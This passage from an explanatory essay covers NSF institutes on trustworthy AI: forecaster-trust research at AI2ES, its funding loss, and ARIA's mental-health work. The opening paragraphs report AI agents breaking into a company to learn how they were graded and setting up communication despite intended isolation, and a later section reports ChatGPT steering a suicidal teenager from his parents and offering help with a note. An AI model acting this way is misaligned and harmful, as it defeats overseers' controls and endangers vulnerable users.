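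The cases fit his worry about unstated expectations much better. Someone who designs an evaluation might not think to forbid breaking into another company to learn how it is graded, just as someone who wants a picture of a fireplace doesn't think to forbid nudity. Unstated expectations don't explain everything, though. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but METR found that they had set up communication. A barrier makes it fairly clear what people want, so the agents' failure was at least partly one of adhering to expectations.

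Developers have largely gone against Daumé's advice to pursue augmentation. Agents now do long tasks alone, especially in software. In the Roadmap interview, he didn't expect anyone to deploy "any time soon" an assistant that could break a broad instruction into steps and build up common ground with its user on the steps it didn't know. Agents have become good at the steps, but asking for help would have been more useful in July. Daumé was already working on agents that ask for help before ChatGPT came out. But an agent asks only when it recognizes that it might be wrong, and Anthropic's models saw signs that their surroundings were real, discounted them and carried on.

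## Other directors whose institutes study trustworthy or safe AI

Amy McGovern, a professor of computer science and meteorology at the University of Oklahoma, has directed AI2ES since NSF funded it in 2020. She finished her doctorate in 2002 and says she has been doing AI "since before AI was cool" (Riddle, 2025, *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*). Her institute brought together seven universities to study hazards such as hail, hurricanes and poor visibility, and to learn what makes people believe an AI forecast.

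One of its models predicts when the water near Corpus Christi, Texas, will get cold enough to stun sea turtles. Stunned turtles float to the surface, where boats run them over. With a high-confidence forecast, the authorities can close the bay in time and rescuers know when to go out. The forecast also keeps the closures short, which McGovern says saves hundreds of thousands of dollars. It is only useful if the people who close the bay believe it, and a false alarm costs them money.

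### What trustworthy means to a forecaster

AI2ES studied professional forecasters more than any other users. Forecasters, who have many models to look at and little time, need to judge whether a particular model is likely to be right about a particular storm, rather than whether AI in general is reliable. One forecaster told the institute's researchers that experienced colleagues build up a mental "catalog or library" of which models do well in which conditions.

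In *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts*, McGovern (2025) defined trust as the degree to which someone relies on something under uncertainty, and trustworthiness as an assessment of whether, why or how far someone should trust it. This definition makes trustworthiness a judgment about a system, whereas NSF's 2019 call had mostly listed properties of the system itself. In *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), including McGovern, argue that nobody can completely guarantee trustworthiness or build it fully into an AI method.

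If trustworthiness is something people perceive, then a bad model that impresses everyone counts as trustworthy, which McGovern presumably doesn't want. In a later talk, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Weather*, McGovern (2026) described trustworthy AI as providing "timely, reliable, and actionable information to decision makers". A model can fail that standard no matter how much people like it. The institute needed both reliable models and forecasters who could tell which ones were reliable.

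### Sixteen forecasters and two new models

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues, including McGovern, interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about how they judge whether AI guidance is trustworthy. The interviews took place online between October 2021 and May 2022 and usually lasted about an hour and a half. Each forecaster looked at one of two prototypes. One predicted the chance of severe hail, and the other predicted whether storms would be supercells (strong rotating storms), organized lines or disorganized. Each storm type brings different hazards.

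The interviews followed the same steps for both models:

1. The forecaster read a slide of basic background and rated the model's trustworthiness from 0 to 10.
2. The forecaster read six more pieces of information while thinking aloud, and sorted each by whether it raised, lowered or didn't affect the model's trustworthiness. They covered matters such as how the developers had trained the model, who the developers were, and how well earlier predictions had matched the weather.
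3. The forecaster rated the model again.

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. Evidence about past accuracy raised trust for 14 of the 16. Learning who had built the model raised it for 11, partly because the teams included people with forecasting experience. Some forecasters were told the product was AI and others were told only that it was "new guidance", but the wording made no meaningful difference to the results.

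Nobody gave a 10, and one forecaster whose rating rose from 2 to 8 still wanted personal experience with the model before trusting it further. Cains and colleagues concluded that forecasters come to trust a model gradually, by checking it against past cases and then watching how it performs during real weather. Good documentation from the developer can speed up this process but probably can't replace it.

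The study is better evidence about how forecasters form opinions than about whether those opinions are right. The developers supplied the material, and the researchers didn't test whether forecasters would rate a deliberately poor model lower. The closest thing to such a test was the storm-type model, which its developers had trained on the output of one weather simulation and then applied to another, a common source of error in AI models. Of the nine forecasters who saw this information, two trusted the model less, three didn't change their view and four trusted it more, in some cases because the predicted storms were where they expected them.

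A later experiment, in spring 2024, compared people's opinions of forecasts with objective scores. AI2ES researchers and colleagues asked visitors to a federal weather testbed to judge seven-day forecasts from three global AI models and from the GFS, the US government's conventional global model. By McGovern's account, participants rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days and GraphCast, the most popular of the AI models, best on four. They favored the GFS more often than it scored best on objective measures. The researchers thought this was probably because its maps showed more realistic detail. If so, participants trusted the AI models too little because of how their maps looked.

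In 29 interviews, including the original 16, forecasters also said AI might miss extreme or rare events because it had few examples to learn from. They feared that people would rely on it outside the conditions it was designed for, or that it would push forecasters out of the process.

### Thirteen ways for AI to go wrong

McGovern's fullest published account of AI's dangers is McGovern, Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues (2021), *The Need for Ethical, Responsible, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Environmental Sciences*. It argues against the idea that environmental science is safe from the biases found in fields like criminal justice because its data come from observations and its methods from mathematics. The paper lists 13 ways AI can go wrong, three to do with training data, six with models and four with workforce and society. These are some of its examples:

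| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | People report more hail near roads and cities, so a model that learns from the reports may predict too little in the countryside. |
| Deliberately false data | Someone hacked a public storm-reporting system and entered a line of wind reports along Alabama's border. |
| A faulty strategy | A tornado model still predicted a high chance of tornadoes when its radar image was mostly noise. |
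| Lack of robustness | A simple model received an unusual input and predicted a local temperature hotter than the surface of the sun. |
| Deployment before the model is ready | Three versions of a commercial system gave Seattle very different damage maps for the same hypothetical earthquake. |

McGovern and colleagues worry more about plausible errors than about ones like the sun example, which no forecaster would believe. Some generative models fill gaps in weather data with realistic detail, and could insert a storm feature that doesn't exist. In a region with few instruments, forecasters might have nothing to check it against for hours. The blind users in the TRAILS diary study had the same problem with answers they couldn't easily check.

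Seattle had nearly finished planning its earthquake shelters around the first version of the system, and had to rework the plans. One cause was a programming error that counted each apartment in a high-rise as a separate building. Someone with local knowledge might well have caught the error early, and the paper recommends involving such people from the start. Daumé's institute made the same recommendation based on work on language and fairness.

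The social problems on the list include global weather products that undercut local forecasting services in developing countries, and data collection without the consent of the people affected. The paper also covers the carbon emissions from training AI.

All of these harms come from systems that give people information. The paper doesn't discuss existential risk, and there is little reason to in an article about models that only forecast the weather. The tornado model comes closest to what alignment researchers worry about, because it had learned something other than what its developers intended. They discovered this by examining the model before a forecaster had to depend on it. Larger models are harder to examine, and a hidden flaw matters more when a system can act on its own conclusions.

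### How AI2ES lost its funding

In 2025 (June, according to Riddle), McGovern learned by email that NSF would not fund AI2ES for a second five years. Alan Gerard, a retired federal meteorologist, made the decision public around the start of September in balancedweather's *NSF terminates funding for its main meteorology focused AI institute*. AI2ES had received about $20 million and had expected the same amount again. In its first five years, its researchers published more than 130 peer-reviewed papers and mentored more than 75 students.

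McGovern said that the decision "destroys AI2ES", according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. She argued that a large grant gets people at seven universities working together when they normally wouldn't, and that small grants to one or two researchers can't do this. She was also concerned about training, asking, "If we're not doing it, who is doing it?"

Philippe Tissot, a co-PI at Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, called the loss a missed opportunity and said "our competitors in other countries are not slowing down". The grant had supported about 50 students at his university, almost all American. The institute had recruited ten of them from a community college.

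These are good arguments for funding almost any AI research, and they match the Trump administration's stated priorities. Gerard's argument was specific to AI2ES, which he told FedScoop had worked to make sure forecasters and the public would understand and trust AI products. He thought the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, would struggle to set up something similar alone and might depend more on private companies. He considered this worse because AI forecasts were improving so quickly, and noted that a Google DeepMind system had produced the most accurate track forecasts for Atlantic storms so far that season.

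NSF praised the "pioneering cohort" of early institutes and said several were reaching the end of their planned awards. This doesn't explain why NSF renewed three other institutes of the same age but not this one.

The White House budget office did give NPR a reason, saying the program had "wasted taxpayer funds to place climate change hysteria in AI models". Kevin Johnson, who had recently left a job as an NSF program officer, said he didn't know why NSF had cut the program, but the cut looked like preparation for a smaller budget. He said the threat of cuts had already changed decisions in his division.

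Johnson's explanation is plausible for NSF as a whole but doesn't explain why AI2ES in particular lost funding. The budget office's explanation fits AI2ES better, since the institute has "climate" in its name and described its purpose partly as improving climate resilience. But the office gave this reason after the decision, and NSF didn't give it in its own statement. "Hysteria" is also a poor description of models for hail and cold-stunned turtles. The decision may have been political, or reviewers may have rated the proposal below the others. If the budget office was right, the objection was to the institute's climate work and had little to do with its work on trustworthy AI.

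NSF gave the institute a one-year no-cost extension to finish spending its original grant. That year should have ended by about the fall of 2026, so that money is no longer available unless NSF allowed more time. Gerard had reported that the institute's leaders would try to keep it going with other grants. In February 2026 McGovern was still using the title of director, and told an audience that trustworthy AI for weather would "continue in many ways". She called for more large grants and a new center backed by several government agencies and sectors.

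Some of the work has already moved elsewhere. McGovern advises Brightband, an organization that builds AI weather forecasting tools, and is helping to develop its Extreme Weather Bench. This is an open collection of severe events, such as the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, with the data and code to test how well different models predict them. It addresses the forecasters' fear that AI will miss rare events by letting them look up how a model did on some. But it can't replace the interviews, which AI2ES had been using to find out whether forecasters would believe such results.

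### Ellie Pavlick and AI for mental health

Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, directs ARIA, NSF's institute on AI assistants. NSF announced ARIA's grant in July 2025, around the time AI2ES was losing its renewal. Pavlick studies whether machines understand the words they use, which Brown Alumni Magazine (2025) calls one of AI's most perplexing puzzles.

The question matters in practice for ARIA, which is starting with mental and behavioral health. A language model can write a warm, fluent reply to someone in distress, and people normally take such a reply from another person as a sign of understanding. If the model's fluency isn't a sign of understanding, users will find it hard to judge how much to rely on the model, especially in a crisis.

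Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald (2025) that the institute chose mental health because it involves many "really hard problems that current AI can't handle". News stories about chatbots harming users' mental health had made the question "What do we actually want from AI?" more urgent for her. Brown University (2025) reported when the grant was announced that she also thought a safe system for this kind of care would need abilities well beyond those of the most advanced chatbots. Language models have improved greatly since then, but mostly at tasks such as mathematics and programming, where answers are much easier to check.

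Brown Alumni Magazine illustrates the danger with the case of a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. As his father later found out, ChatGPT had steered the boy away from confiding in his parents and had offered help with a suicide note. The family filed a wrongful death lawsuit that August.

This case is far from human extinction, but it also doesn't fit Daumé's view that the real concern is a bad guy with an AI. Nobody was using the chatbot to hurt the boy. He was an ordinary user harmed by what the chatbot said to him in a conversation, and rules against criminal misuse would not address that.

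ARIA's researchers plan to study human and machine cognition together and use the results to design better assistants. They come from computer science, psychology, neuroscience, law, philosophy and education. The award runs from October 2025 to September 2030, according to C4TBH, Dartmouth's center for technology and behavioral health. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown co-leads ARIA with Pavlick, and Lisa Marsch leads the work on behavioral and mental health. Dartmouth will put the AI into devices and wearable sensors that assess a person and offer help suited to them, so an assistant could respond to more than what the person types.

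NSF wants ARIA's assistants to be both safer and better at adapting to each user, and these aims can conflict. An assistant that adapts to what a teenager asks for may help him hide his distress. A safe assistant would sometimes have to go against what the user wants at that moment, and ARIA will need a defensible way to decide when. It will also need a measure of success other than user satisfaction, since people may be happiest with an assistant that agrees with them.

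On Masters of Scale's *Can AI be the new frontier for mental health support?*, Pavlick and Soraya Darabi, who invests in mental health startups, also discussed the benefits and drawbacks of chatbot therapy, AI friends and AI romantic partners. When ARIA formally launched on November 20 and 21, 2025, Brown University (2025) noted that the use of AI for mental health was already growing. Many people will therefore have relied on commercial chatbots for support before the institute's five years are up.
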